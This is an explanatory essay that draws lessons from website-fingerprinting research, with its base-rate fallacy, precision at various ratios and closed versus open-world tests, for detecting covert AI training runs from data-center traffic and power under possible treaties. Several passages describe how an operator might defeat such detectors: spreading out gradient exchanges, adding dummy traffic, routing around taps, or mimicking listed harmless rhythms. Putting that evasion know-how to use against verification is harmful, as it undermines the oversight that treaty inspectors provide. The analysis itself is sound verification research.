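# Lessons from website fingerprinting for detecting covert AI training in encrypted traffic

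## How encrypted traffic reveals websites and AI training

Website fingerprinting is the attempt to identify which website or page someone is visiting from encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. The observer uses only metadata: each packet's size, direction and timing. Computer scientists mostly study the technique as a threat to privacy. More recently, researchers who work on possible international agreements about AI have proposed a related technique, in which an inspector records a data center's traffic and infers whether the chips inside are training a new AI model or serving users with an existing one. Only small prototypes of such a detector exist. Researchers have published accuracy figures for website fingerprinting for years, and they have long disputed how many of those figures hold up outside the laboratory. A treaty inspector would face much of the same dispute.

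### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption scrambles the content of a message so that only someone with the key can read it. It does not hide the fact that a message passed. Anyone with access to the cable can still count the bytes, note the direction and look at a clock. Suppose someone opens a news page over an ordinary encrypted connection. A recording of the first moments might look like this (the numbers are invented):

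| Time (milliseconds) | Direction | Size (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | out | 610 |
| 48 | in | 1,500 |
| 49 | in | 1,500 |
| 49 | in | 870 |
| 75 | out | 540 |
| 76 | out | 560 |
| 131 | in | 1,500 |

Such a recording is called a trace. The observer cannot read the page, but can see a short request, a reply of 3,870 bytes, and then two more requests almost at once, as happens when a page loads two images. A page with nine images and a video would produce a different sequence. Because the same page produces roughly the same sequence on each visit, the sequence can serve as a fingerprint.

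The usual target of this research is Tor, an anonymity network used mainly for web browsing. Tor sends traffic through three relays, mostly run by volunteers, under layers of encryption, so that no single relay can identify both the user and the site they are visiting. It also packs the traffic into cells of a fixed size, about 512 bytes, which makes the last column of the table above useless to an attacker. The other two columns remain useful, and *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) describes how attackers exploit them.

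### From a trace to a guess

The attacker first chooses the pages they want to recognize, called the monitored set. They visit each page many times from their own computer, usually with an automated browser, and record a trace of every visit. Because they know which page they loaded, they can label every trace correctly. They then train a classifier on the labelled traces. This program, now often a neural network, learns the patterns that distinguish one page's traces from another's.

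The attacker then turns to someone else's traffic, which they must observe from a point close to that person, such as the person's internet provider or the first of the three Tor relays. The attacker can see the person's internet address from either point, so Tor hides only the destination. The classifier takes the new trace and outputs a guess at the destination, which is either one of the monitored pages or "none of these".

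The procedure takes little effort because websites are public, so an attacker can load the same page as the victim as often as they like. The weakness is that the practice traces come from the attacker's own browser and connection on a particular day. Shadbeh and colleagues list conditions that many earlier evaluations assumed, including stable browser versions, steady network speeds and users who open one page at a time.

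### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers test these classifiers in two settings. In a closed world, every test trace belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. An open world, like real browsing, also includes traces of pages that were not in the training data, and the classifier has to reject these.

Take an invented open-world test with 100 traces from the monitored set and 1,000 from other pages:

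| | Flagged as monitored | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored traces | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unmonitored traces | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of monitored traces that the classifier correctly flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of unmonitored traces that it wrongly flags, 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The classifier raised 120 flags and 90 of them were right, which gives 75%. (Where the monitored set holds several pages and the classifier must name one, naming the wrong one also counts as a mistake.)

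Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 1,060 out of 1,100, or 96%. The same test could therefore be accurately described as 96%, 90% or 75% successful, depending on the measure used. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row, so adding more unmonitored traces of the same kind does not change them. Precision is calculated from a column that mixes the two rows, so it can fall steeply when monitored traces are rare. A closed-world test has no row of unmonitored traces, so it cannot provide a false-positive rate, however high its accuracy.

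### Taps in a data center

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs. Verification is central to the plan because the parties do not trust each other. Under such a cap, a data center's operator (many papers say "prover") might hide a training run from the inspector (or "verifier"), the party that checks compliance.

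No treaty of this kind is in force. After a summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). In late November, they reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in major military decisions (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither agreement limits AI training. The same month, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing.

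Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link without disrupting it, are the tool most often proposed for reading a data center's traffic. On optical fiber, a simple splitter can divert some of the light. Copper cables are harder to tap because the device has to capture the signal electronically and send it on. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note by nacicankaya last updated in April 2026, distinguishes two places to put taps. Taps at the edge of the data center record "north-south" traffic, which includes users' prompts, the model's answers and the operator's administrative logins. Taps between servers record "east-west" traffic, most of which is numbers exchanged among the chips.

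By the note's estimate, a block of 256 AI chips serving a chatbot sends about 0.77 gigabits per second to the outside world, which a cheap network card could record. The links from the same block to its neighbors could carry about 205 terabits per second, which is too much to store, so the note suggests sampling the links at random. A tap also misses any traffic that stays below its level in the network. Some of Google's pods hold more than 9,000 chips, and nacicankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without sending traffic past a tap between pods.

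Most designs for taps go beyond metadata. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that would hash and timestamp everything entering or leaving a cluster, so the operator could later show that the declared work matches the record. The "fingerprints" in that title have little to do with website fingerprinting. They are cryptographic hashes, short codes that identify an exact piece of data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also makes taps the default way to gather evidence, and lists distinguishing training from serving as one of several uses.

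Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that taps help only if the data between chips is unencrypted or the operator shares the decryption key. Much of the traffic inside data centers is unencrypted today, according to nacicankaya, although the chip maker NVIDIA is moving toward encrypting it. An operator may still refuse to expose model weights or users' conversations. An inspector who cannot read the traffic's content, or is not allowed to, has only its sizes, directions and times, which is roughly the information a website fingerprinter has. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a prototype for this situation that measures only the amount and rate of communication. They also mention two groups, Ulyssean and Amodo, that have prototyped physical taps.

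### Why training leaves a pattern

To train a large model quickly, an operator puts copies of it on many groups of chips and gives each group different data. Each group runs its data through its copy and computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. To keep the copies identical, the groups exchange and combine their gradients, then apply the same update before starting the next batch. A long run repeats this cycle many times. Serving users, which engineers call inference, involves no such exchange, because each copy can answer prompts without anything from the others.

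Sarbakysh and Moskvin put rough numbers on the difference, using DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one full gradient takes up

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 terabytes,

and each server sends and receives that much at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the link carries around 270 gigabytes per second. For serving, they assume a group of 72 chips that each handle 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) per second, at two bytes per token:

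72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second.

Training thus needs more than 100,000 times as much communication between groups. The two researchers admit that their inputs are rough, but either could be wrong by a factor of ten and the difference would still be large. They also found a difference of similar size in their own small test on two servers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using the gap to prevent training as well as detect it. For example, chips could be grouped in sets of 128, with fast links inside each set and very slow links to the outside that could carry text but have far too little capacity for gradients.

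All of this concerns traffic *between* copies of the model. A single copy of a large model usually occupies many chips, which exchange data heavily whether they are training or serving, so a tap inside such a group would record heavy traffic in both cases. A tap at the edge of the data center would miss the gradients of any run that fits inside, because they never leave the building. Edge taps are the cheapest to install, but they are poorly placed for spotting the gradient pattern and are useful mainly for accounting for the instructions that go in and the results that come out.

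The pattern also has exceptions. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, consists largely of inference with a little conventional training mixed in. A method called LoRA trains only a small fraction of a model's weights, so the chips exchange less data. DiLoCo, a technique for training across slow connections, lets each group of chips work alone for perhaps hundreds of steps before synchronizing. An operator who isn't training can also cause a large burst of traffic by loading a model onto its chips, though this traffic flows only one way. Training takes more varied forms than a visit to a particular newspaper's front page, so a detector that recognizes one form may miss another.

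### How far the analogy goes

In both settings, someone infers a hidden activity from metadata, using a classifier trained on examples gathered under particular conditions. The inspector would also face an open world, because companies use many chips for experiments that look like neither a standard training run nor a standard chatbot service, and AI chips can run weather simulations too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested none of these workloads.

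In website fingerprinting, the observer is an attacker, and the person observed has merely opened a web page. Under a treaty, however, the observer is an inspector who is present by agreement, and the party with something to hide may be a government. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to defeat verification will come from well-resourced states. If fingerprinting fails under realistic conditions, Tor's users are safer, but if a training detector fails under such conditions, the treaty becomes harder to verify.

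The inspector will also have more trouble finding examples. It can't obtain a rival's secret training run to practice on, and test runs on its own machines will differ from the operator's in software and hardware. Scher and Thiergart suggest temporary access to the operator's code, which would provide correctly labelled data from the system in question. This would help a good deal with ordinary workloads but less with covert ones, since an operator planning a violation would be unlikely to volunteer the code for it.

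Inspectors have more time to detect a covert training run than an observer has to identify a web page, which loads in seconds. Baker and colleagues want to oversee uses of AI chips that occupy thousands of chips for multiple months, and even thirty days contain 8,640 five-minute windows in which a detector could catch a covert run. But the results from those windows are not independent. If the operator's software exchanges gradients in a way that was absent from the detector's training data, the detector will probably miss it in every window. An unusual but lawful workload may cause false alarms just as consistently.

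Unlike a website fingerprinter, an inspector can also ask questions. If the operator has declared what each cluster is doing, the inspector only has to check whether the traffic fits the declaration. Inspectors could also visit the building, count the chips and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart stress that such access can often replace technical methods that are not ready. Baker and colleagues treat taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification, alongside others such as whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence, and they caution that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

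However, the operator's control of the system could make training harder to detect. A Tor user controls one end of a connection and the website controls the other, but a data center's operator may control both ends of every internal link, along with the software that decides when the servers exchange data and how much. Such an operator could spread the exchanges out, hide them in dummy traffic or try to route them around the tap. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the operator also ran the measuring software, and they call that version "trivially spoofable". Sealed taps under the inspector's control would make the measurements harder to fake, but the operator could still reshape the traffic before it reached the taps.

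## Why a low false-positive rate can still yield mostly false alarms

Suppose an inspector has a sealed tap and the operator does not try to disguise its traffic. The detector flags 98% of traces from covert training and only 0.5% of traces from lawful work. Even with error rates this low, the probability that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all observed traces that come from covert training.

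If one in every 1,001 traces comes from covert training, then 1,001,000 traces include 1,000 covert ones, and the detector flags 980 of them. It also flags 0.5% of the million lawful traces, which adds 5,000 false alarms. Only 980 of the 5,980 alarms, about 16%, are correct. People who judge such cases by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2018) illustrates it with a boy who cries wolf whenever he sees one, and also on 20% of the days without a wolf. If a wolf comes once every 46 days, only a tenth of his cries are true.

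### From Bayes' theorem to r-precision

A laboratory test measures how often covert training sets off an alarm. The inspector wants the reverse, the probability that an alarm comes from covert training. Bayes' theorem converts one into the other. With V for "the trace comes from the monitored set" and A for "the detector raises an alarm",

P(V | A) = P(A | V) × P(V) / [P(A | V) × P(V) + P(A | not V) × P(not V)].

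Here P(A | V) is the recall, or true-positive rate (TPR), P(A | not V) is the false-positive rate (FPR), and P(V) is the base rate. Dividing everything by P(V), and writing r for the number of unmonitored traces per monitored one, gives

precision = TPR / (TPR + r × FPR).

The base rate is 1 / (1 + r), so r = 1,000 means one monitored trace in 1,001.

Website fingerprinting adds a complication: a classifier that has to name the page may mistake one monitored page for another, which Wang calls a wrong positive. The wrong-positive rate (WPR) is the share of monitored traces that end this way. Wrong positives belong in the denominator as well:

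r-precision = TPR / (TPR + WPR + r × FPR).

Only the false-positive rate is multiplied by r, because wrong positives come from monitored traces and don't increase with unmonitored traffic. Some earlier studies combined the two kinds of error, which makes precision look worse than it is, as Wang pointed out in *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2020).

The same complication could arise if an inspector asks a detector to distinguish pretraining (building a model from scratch) from fine-tuning (adjusting an existing one). If the detector names the right kind for 90% of training traces and the wrong kind for 8%, then at r = 100 and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.08 + 0.50), or 61%. If the inspector only cares whether any training is happening, the 8% count as correct detections, so WPR is zero and precision is 66%.

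The table applies the formula to the invented detector, with recall at 98%, the false-positive rate at 0.5% and WPR at zero.

| r | Base rate | False alarms per 98 correct ones | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 5 | 95% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50 | 66% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 500 | 16% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.010% | 5,000 | 2% | 99.5% |

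Half of the alarms are false once r reaches TPR / FPR, here 196. Better recall barely helps, because at r = 1,000 even a detector that never missed a covert run would have a precision of only 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% would raise precision to 66%, provided recall did not fall. The condition on recall matters because throwing away alarms at random also lowers the false-positive rate. As Wang notes, this removes correct alarms in the same proportion and leaves precision unchanged.

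An alarm multiplies the odds of covert training by the ratio of 196, whatever those odds were beforehand. At r = 1,000, it raises the probability from 0.1% to 16%, so an alarm that is probably false may still be a good reason to look more closely.

### From break-ins to Tor

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms are the main limit on intrusion-detection systems, which scan a network's logs for signs of a break-in. A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson considered an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users. Its computers write a million log records a day, and two break-ins a day leave marks on ten records each. If ten records count as one event, the system has to find two bad events among 100,000. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce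 about 100 false alarms a day alongside the two real ones, so the precision, or share of alarms that are real, would be 2%. A system that never missed an attack would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. At the same false-alarm rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would be only 58%.

Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, but studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. Several of the intrusion detectors with published results had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imaginary office. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that the fallacy was still in effect. Most machine-learning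 detectors had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with a rare exception at 1 in 1,000.

Mike Perry, a Tor developer, brought the argument to website fingerprinting in 2013, in the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks*. Perry took a classifier with 60% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate and assumed that one traffic pattern in 1,000 came from a censored page. Only about 10% of its alarms would be right, so a censor who acted on them would mostly disrupt innocent traffic. Perry then considered an observer who wants to list everyone who visits a forbidden page. If errors are independent, a person who loads N innocent pages sets off at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − FPR)^N. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which Perry thought was typical of the literature, the list would include 18% of innocent users after 100 page loads each and 86.5% after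 1,000.

Some researchers reported precision, but Wang found that they had calculated it from the counts in their own test sets. Those sets often held similar numbers of monitored and unmonitored traces, so using their counts amounted to assuming that people spend about half their browsing on the monitored pages. In Wang's comparison, the precision of the most precise existing classifier fell from 99.5% at r = 1 to 14% at r = 1,000.

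### What accuracy and ROC curves hide

In the table, accuracy rises with r while precision falls sharply. Accuracy rises because the hypothetical detector classifies lawful traces correctly slightly more often than covert ones, and a higher r means a larger share of lawful traces. At r = 1,000, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, which is more accurate than the hypothetical one.

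Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves hide the problem in a different way. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. To draw the curve, researchers vary the threshold and plot recall against the false-positive rate. Neither quantity depends on r, so the curve looks the same whether covert training makes up half of the traffic or a ten-thousandth of it. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) points out that nobody can calculate precision from a ROC curve without knowing the ratio between the classes.

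The scale of the plot makes this worse. On a chart ten centimeters wide, a false-positive rate of 0.5% is half a millimeter from the left edge, and a rate of 0.005% is practically on it. A reader could hardly tell the two apart, yet at r = 1,000 and 98% recall they give precisions of 16% and 95%. Axelsson had to cut off the horizontal axis at 0.01% to compare the best intrusion detectors.

A precision-recall curve has precision on one axis, so a high share of false alarms is immediately visible. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends these curves for rare events but warns that they mislead if the test set contains too many examples of the rare class. On a test set with equal numbers of covert and lawful traces, the invented detector would have 99.5% precision, and its precision-recall curve would look as reassuring as its ROC curve. Researchers can avoid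 this by drawing a separate curve for each value of r, as Shadbeh and colleagues did for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For their best classifier, the curves for 1 and 10 nearly coincide, but precision drops quickly at 1,000.

### Watching the same cluster for weeks

An inspector doesn't have to act on one alarm, though, because a long training run produces thousands of windows for the detector to classify. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a related approach for computer networks, in which the defender follows a waiting-time policy because reacting to every signal is costly when intruders are rare.

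An inspector needs to require more than one alarm before acting, because at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a lawful cluster would set off about 43 alarms in the 8,640 five-minute windows of a month. Suppose the inspector acts only on three alarms in a row. If errors are independent, the chance that three given lawful windows all set off the detector is 0.005³, or one in eight million, while three windows of covert training would all do so 94% of the time (0.98³). With 1,000 lawful windows for every window of covert training (r = 1,000), this rule raises precision from 16% to 99.99%.

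The multiplication is valid only if a false alarm in one window tells us nothing about the next. Consider a second detector, for which 0.4% of lawful workloads always look like training, perhaps because they exchange data in a similar rhythm. It flags the remaining workloads at random, 0.1% of the time. Its false-positive rate on a single window is 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.001, again 0.5%. But the workloads that always look like training also produce three alarms in a row every time:

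| How errors arise | False-positive rate, one alarm | False-positive rate, three in a row | Precision at r = 1,000, three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.5% | 0.0000125% | 99.99% |
| Mostly from the same workloads | 0.5% | 0.4% | 19% |

Even waiting for a hundred alarms could not raise precision above 20% at r = 1,000 if 0.4% of lawful workloads still reached that count. A test that takes one window from each workload cannot distinguish the two detectors, because both would show a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Testers would need many windows from each of many different workloads.

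Website fingerprinting researchers have disagreed about whether counting alarms over many page visits can prevent false accusations. Wang modelled an attacker who watches 1,000 visits per person and counts the alarms. Using a classifier tuned to reject doubtful matches, the attacker identified 99% of the people who made 1% of their visits to sensitive pages and wrongly accused no one. Without the tuning, the attacker accused a quarter of the innocent people. Perry argued in the Tor Project critique that false positives are tied to particular pages. If an innocent page resembles the target closely enough, the classifier will misidentify it on every visit, and someone who reads it daily will look more suspicious each day.

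For AI training, the most developed answer uses electrical power instead of network traffic. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center whose power draw rises and falls about once a second during training, as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. Their detector checks five-minute windows for that rhythm and raises false alarms in 1% of them. To judge a whole day, they compare each window's score with those of 5,000 lawful windows and calculate p, roughly the share of lawful windows that look at least as suspicious. They then multiply the values of 1 / (2√p) for successive windows and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.5 multiplies the total by 0.7, and one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. If lawful windows are independent, the multiplier averages about 1 for them, and the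 chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% however long the inspector watches.

The day-long test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated lawful days. In one experiment, the operator disguised training by varying the amount of work in each step, and some of these runs set off the detector in only 8–20% of windows. The test caught all of those runs within six hours, but after a full day it still missed 13% of runs that used a different version of the disguise.

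The same multiplication can also flag a lawful workload that always looks slightly odd. A window with p = 0.2 would not trigger the five-minute detector, since a fifth of all lawful windows look at least as suspicious. But if every window has p = 0.2, each one multiplies the running product by 1.12, and the product passes 1,000 after 62 windows, or a little over five hours. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee assumes independence and that a real facility's false alarms could be more correlated, for instance because of a background load that persists for weeks. They also name lawful workloads that might have a training-like rhythm, such as servers that only read prompts, or bulk model evaluation.

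Persistent false alarms have occurred on real hardware. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single AI chip and trained a monitor to flag time windows that differed from recordings of the declared work. An alarm required three flagged windows out of five. With complete recordings, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. When the recordings covered only text generation, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, although idling was declared and lawful. The three-out-of-five rule didn't prevent this because the monitor flagged nearly every idle window.

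Persistent false alarms are easier to investigate. Kimpson calls this failure "loud" because the inspector can see that the monitor is flagging declared work and can record the missing activity. One inquiry may then settle thousands of alarms, which isn't possible when errors are random. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each facility, much as gravitational-wave astronomers list the known hums of their instruments. They add that an operator who knew the list could shift covert training to a listed rhythm.

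### What counts as one observation

So far, an observation has mostly meant a five-minute window, but it could also be a job (one program that the operator submits to the cluster) or a month of a cluster's activity. Axelsson called this choice the unit of analysis problem and admitted to partly avoiding it by fixing the unit at ten log records.

The choice can change r enormously. In a hypothetical year of twelve 30-day months, monitors observe 1,000 clusters. One cluster hosts a covert run that trains continuously for three months, while the operators complete 400,000 lawful jobs.

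| Unit | Violating | Lawful | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute window | 25,920 | 103.7 million | about 4,000 |
| Cluster-month | 3 | 11,997 | about 4,000 |
| Cluster-year | 1 | 999 | about 1,000 |
| Job, if the covert run is one job | 1 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Job, if the operator splits the run into 500 | 500 | 400,000 | 800 |

Every row describes the same year and the same violation. Jobs are the least reliable unit because the operator decides where one ends and the next begins. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could recognize training by the number of chips a workload uses, because an operator can split a large workload into smaller ones that look innocuous.

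The false-positive rate has to refer to the same unit as r. If errors are independent, a rule that requires three alarms in a row falsely flags one in eight million sets of three windows. But a month contains 8,638 overlapping sets, so the rule would produce a false case in about 0.1% of lawful cluster-months. With 4,000 lawful cluster-months for each violating one, the inspector would open about four false cases for every true one. Requiring a fourth consecutive alarm would bring precision back up to 98%, again only if errors are independent.

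Alarms themselves can be counted in more than one way. When Kimpson's monitor had no recordings of idling, it started just four alarms during the idle period, which sounds tolerable until one learns that they covered nearly all of it. The figure for the working monitor, one false alarm in 8.8 hours, also looks different at scale. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would receive around 27,000 false alarms a day. (A rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain, of course.)

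### A base rate that nobody knows

Nobody knows r for treaty violations. No such treaty is in force, so there are no violations to count. Even a long record might be a poor guide, because a government's decision to cheat would depend partly on its chances of being caught. r is hard to estimate even for web browsing, where data exist. Wang collected browser histories from volunteers and counted visits to 100 popular pages and to 100 pages that various countries ban. For the popular pages, r ranged from 14 to 33 when Wang counted each site once per browsing session. For the banned pages, it ranged from 274 to 54,338, and the highest value came from a volunteer who had visited a banned page only once.

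For this reason Wang recommends calculating precision for several explicit values of r. Evaluations of a treaty detector should do the same, for values of r up to at least 10,000, and should allow for uncertainty in the false-positive rate. In one of Wang's examples, a classifier with 45% recall raises four false alarms on 80,000 unmonitored pages. Its precision at r = 1,000 appears to be 90%, but four false alarms are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely, so Wang would claim only "at least 76%".

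Tests of training detectors will reach this limit much sooner, because lawful AI workloads are harder to collect than web pages. By a common rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms in n independent trials could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3/n, at 95% confidence. A detector that raises none on 300 different lawful workloads could therefore still have a rate of 1%, which at 98% recall and r = 1,000 would make 91% of its alarms false. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same recall and r, the rate must be no higher than about 0.011%. Demonstrating that would require testing roughly 27,500 different lawful workloads without a false alarm.

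## Laboratory benchmarks with closed and open lists of sites

A test with 27,500 lawful workloads would be a huge undertaking for a treaty inspector. Website fingerprinting researchers can load as many innocent pages as they like, yet many of their best-known scores come from closed-world tests, which contain none. These tests are convenient for comparing classifiers on the same traces, but their scores are optimistic as forecasts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor* (2025) reports that researchers generally regard closed-world performance as an upper bound on how well an attack can work.

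### From 3% to 98%

The first attack on Tor hardly worked. In 2009 Herrmann, Wendolsky and Federrath recorded visits to 775 home pages. They recognized more than 90% of the visits through ordinary encrypted tunnels, but only 3% through Tor. Sirinam and Juarez (2018), in *Deep Fingerprinting*, blame the choice of features. The classifier counted how often each packet length occurred, and Tor's fixed-size cells make that count useless. (Random guessing among 775 pages would succeed 0.13% of the time, so the attack still beat chance.)

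Two years later Panchenko and others reached 55% on the same pages, using features that the fixed cell size doesn't hide, such as total packet counts and the ratio of incoming to outgoing packets. Most later records come from lists of about 100 pages, which are easier. *Website Fingerprinting at Internet Scale* (Panchenko, Lanze and colleagues, 2016) reports that an attack from 2012 recognized over 80% of visits on a list of 100 pages but only a little over 70% on a list of 800. In 2013 Wang and Goldberg passed 90% on 100 pages.

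Wang, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, focused more on the open world. They monitored 100 pages blocked by China, the United Kingdom or Saudi Arabia, and mixed in about 5,000 others. Their classifier used nearly 4,000 features to find the training traces most similar to each new trace. It had a recall of 85% at a false-positive rate of 0.6%. The best earlier attack had about the same recall but ten times as many false positives.

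CUMUL, the 2016 attack by Panchenko and colleagues, needs only 104 features. It keeps a running total of packet sizes as a page loads, adding incoming packets and subtracting outgoing ones, and samples that total at 100 evenly spaced points. The other four features are simple counts and sums. On the same 100 sites, it scored 91.4%, against 90.8% for the 2014 attack. Its designers doubted that further gains on such a list would be meaningful, since a classifier could learn peculiarities of those sites.

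Accuracy rose again anyway. Deep Fingerprinting, the neural network that Sirinam and Juarez introduced, reached 98.3% on 95 sites with 1,000 traces each. In an open world with 20,000 unmonitored sites, none of them in the training data, it had 99% precision and 94% recall. That test set held only about two unmonitored traces for every monitored one, however. Wang later ran most of these attacks on a single dataset, with 100 monitored pages and 80,000 others, and calculated their precision at more demanding ratios:

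| Year | Attack | Closed world | Accuracy | Precision at r = 20 | Precision at r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Herrmann and colleagues | 775 pages | 3% | – | – |
| 2011 | Panchenko's first attack | 775 pages | 55% | 51% | 2.2% |
| 2013 | Wang and Goldberg | 100 pages | over 90% | – | – |
| 2014 | Wang and colleagues | 100 pages | 91% | 62% | 3.2% |
| 2016 | CUMUL | 100 pages | 91% | 70% | 4.7% |
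| 2018 | Deep Fingerprinting | 95 sites | 98% | 86% | 14% |

The accuracy column mixes several datasets, so small differences in it mean little. The precision columns come from one dataset and show real progress, but at r = 1,000 about six in seven alarms from the best attack were still wrong.

Deep Fingerprinting remains a standard of comparison. When Shadbeh and colleagues tested leading attacks against a background of real Tor traffic, it still performed best, with 96% precision at r = 10 and 92% recall. Researchers also still run closed-world tests. *Local Order Matters* (November 2026) presents a small neural network that beats an older type of classifier by only 1.8 percentage points on ordinary Tor traffic. The gain is larger on traffic disguised by a defense called FRONT, where the network reaches 54% accuracy. The paper leaves open-world tests to future work.

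### Why a closed-world classifier cannot answer "none of these"

A classifier trained only on pages A, B and C will label a visit to page D as A, B or C, because it scores each known page and always picks the one with the highest score.

The classifier's stated confidence may not reveal the problem. Many neural networks convert their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

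e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ),

where s is the raw score and the sum runs over the known classes. The probabilities therefore add up to 1, with nothing left over for an unknown activity. Imagine a data-center detector that knows two classes, training and serving. A typical training trace gets raw scores of 5.0 and 3.5, which softmax converts to an 82% probability of training. A weather simulation resembles neither class and gets −3.0 and −4.5. Softmax again returns 82%, because only the difference between the scores matters.

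In *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014) tested a closed-world classifier on pages that real people had visited. They trained it on the 100 most popular sites, then took browsing logs from three participants in an earlier study and loaded 100 pages from each log, four times per page. Out of 400 traces per participant, the classifier identified the right site for 38, 56 and 3. Some of the pages belonged to sites outside the training list, which the classifier could not identify. Others were inner pages, such as search results, of sites whose home pages were in the training data.

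Most researchers handle pages outside the monitored list by adding an extra class for "everything else" and filling it with a sample of unmonitored pages. As Sirinam and Juarez raised the number of unmonitored training sites from 900 to 20,000, false positives fell and recall fell slightly. But the classifier learns to reject only pages that resemble something in the sample.

### Four monitored pages and 35,000 others

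Juarez and colleagues also ran a more conventional open-world test. Their imaginary attacker monitored the home pages of Google, Facebook, Wikipedia and Twitter. The training data contained 36 traces of each of the 100 most popular sites, including these four. The test data contained four new traces of each monitored page and one trace of each site ranked from 151st to 34,710th. The classifier only had to decide whether a trace came from any of the monitored pages.

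Accuracy was above 90%, recall was about 80% and the false-positive rate settled near 2.6%. Precision depended on how often people visit the four pages:

| Assumption about visits | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Every page in a world of 30,000 is equally likely | 0.013% | 0.4% |
| As often as the browsing logs show for these home pages | 3.5% | 53% |
| As often as the logs show for four less popular pages | 0.5% | 13% |

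(For the last row the paper prints 0.13%, but its own formula gives 0.13, or 13%.)

The researchers acknowledge that the assumption in the first row is too pessimistic for Google. They thought a government would be more interested in a page like an entry on a whistleblower's blog, which would have a lower base rate than any popular home page. Even with the 96% recall and 0.7% false-positive rate that Deep Fingerprinting achieved four years later, precision in the first row would be only about 2%.

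### Rejecting doubtful matches

If a classifier must always name a page, the attacker can still ignore its least confident answers. Juarez and colleagues added a second step, Classify-Verify, which accepts an answer only if the probability of the best match exceeds a threshold. A variant uses the gap between the best match and the runner-up. They chose the threshold on 90% of the open-world data, using a measure that favors precision over recall, and tested it on the remaining 10%. The best threshold was about 0.21, compared with a probability of 0.01 for a random guess among 100 classes.

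The step cut false positives from 647 to 235, a drop of over 63%, without lowering recall. The new false-positive rate was about 0.68%. With 30,000 equally likely pages, this would raise precision from 0.4% to roughly 1.5%.

On the three people's browsing, rejection removed more errors but also some correct answers:

| | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
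|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 362 | 108 | 38 | 31 |
| Second person | 344 | 32 | 56 | 27 |
| Third person | 397 | 41 | 3 | 1 |

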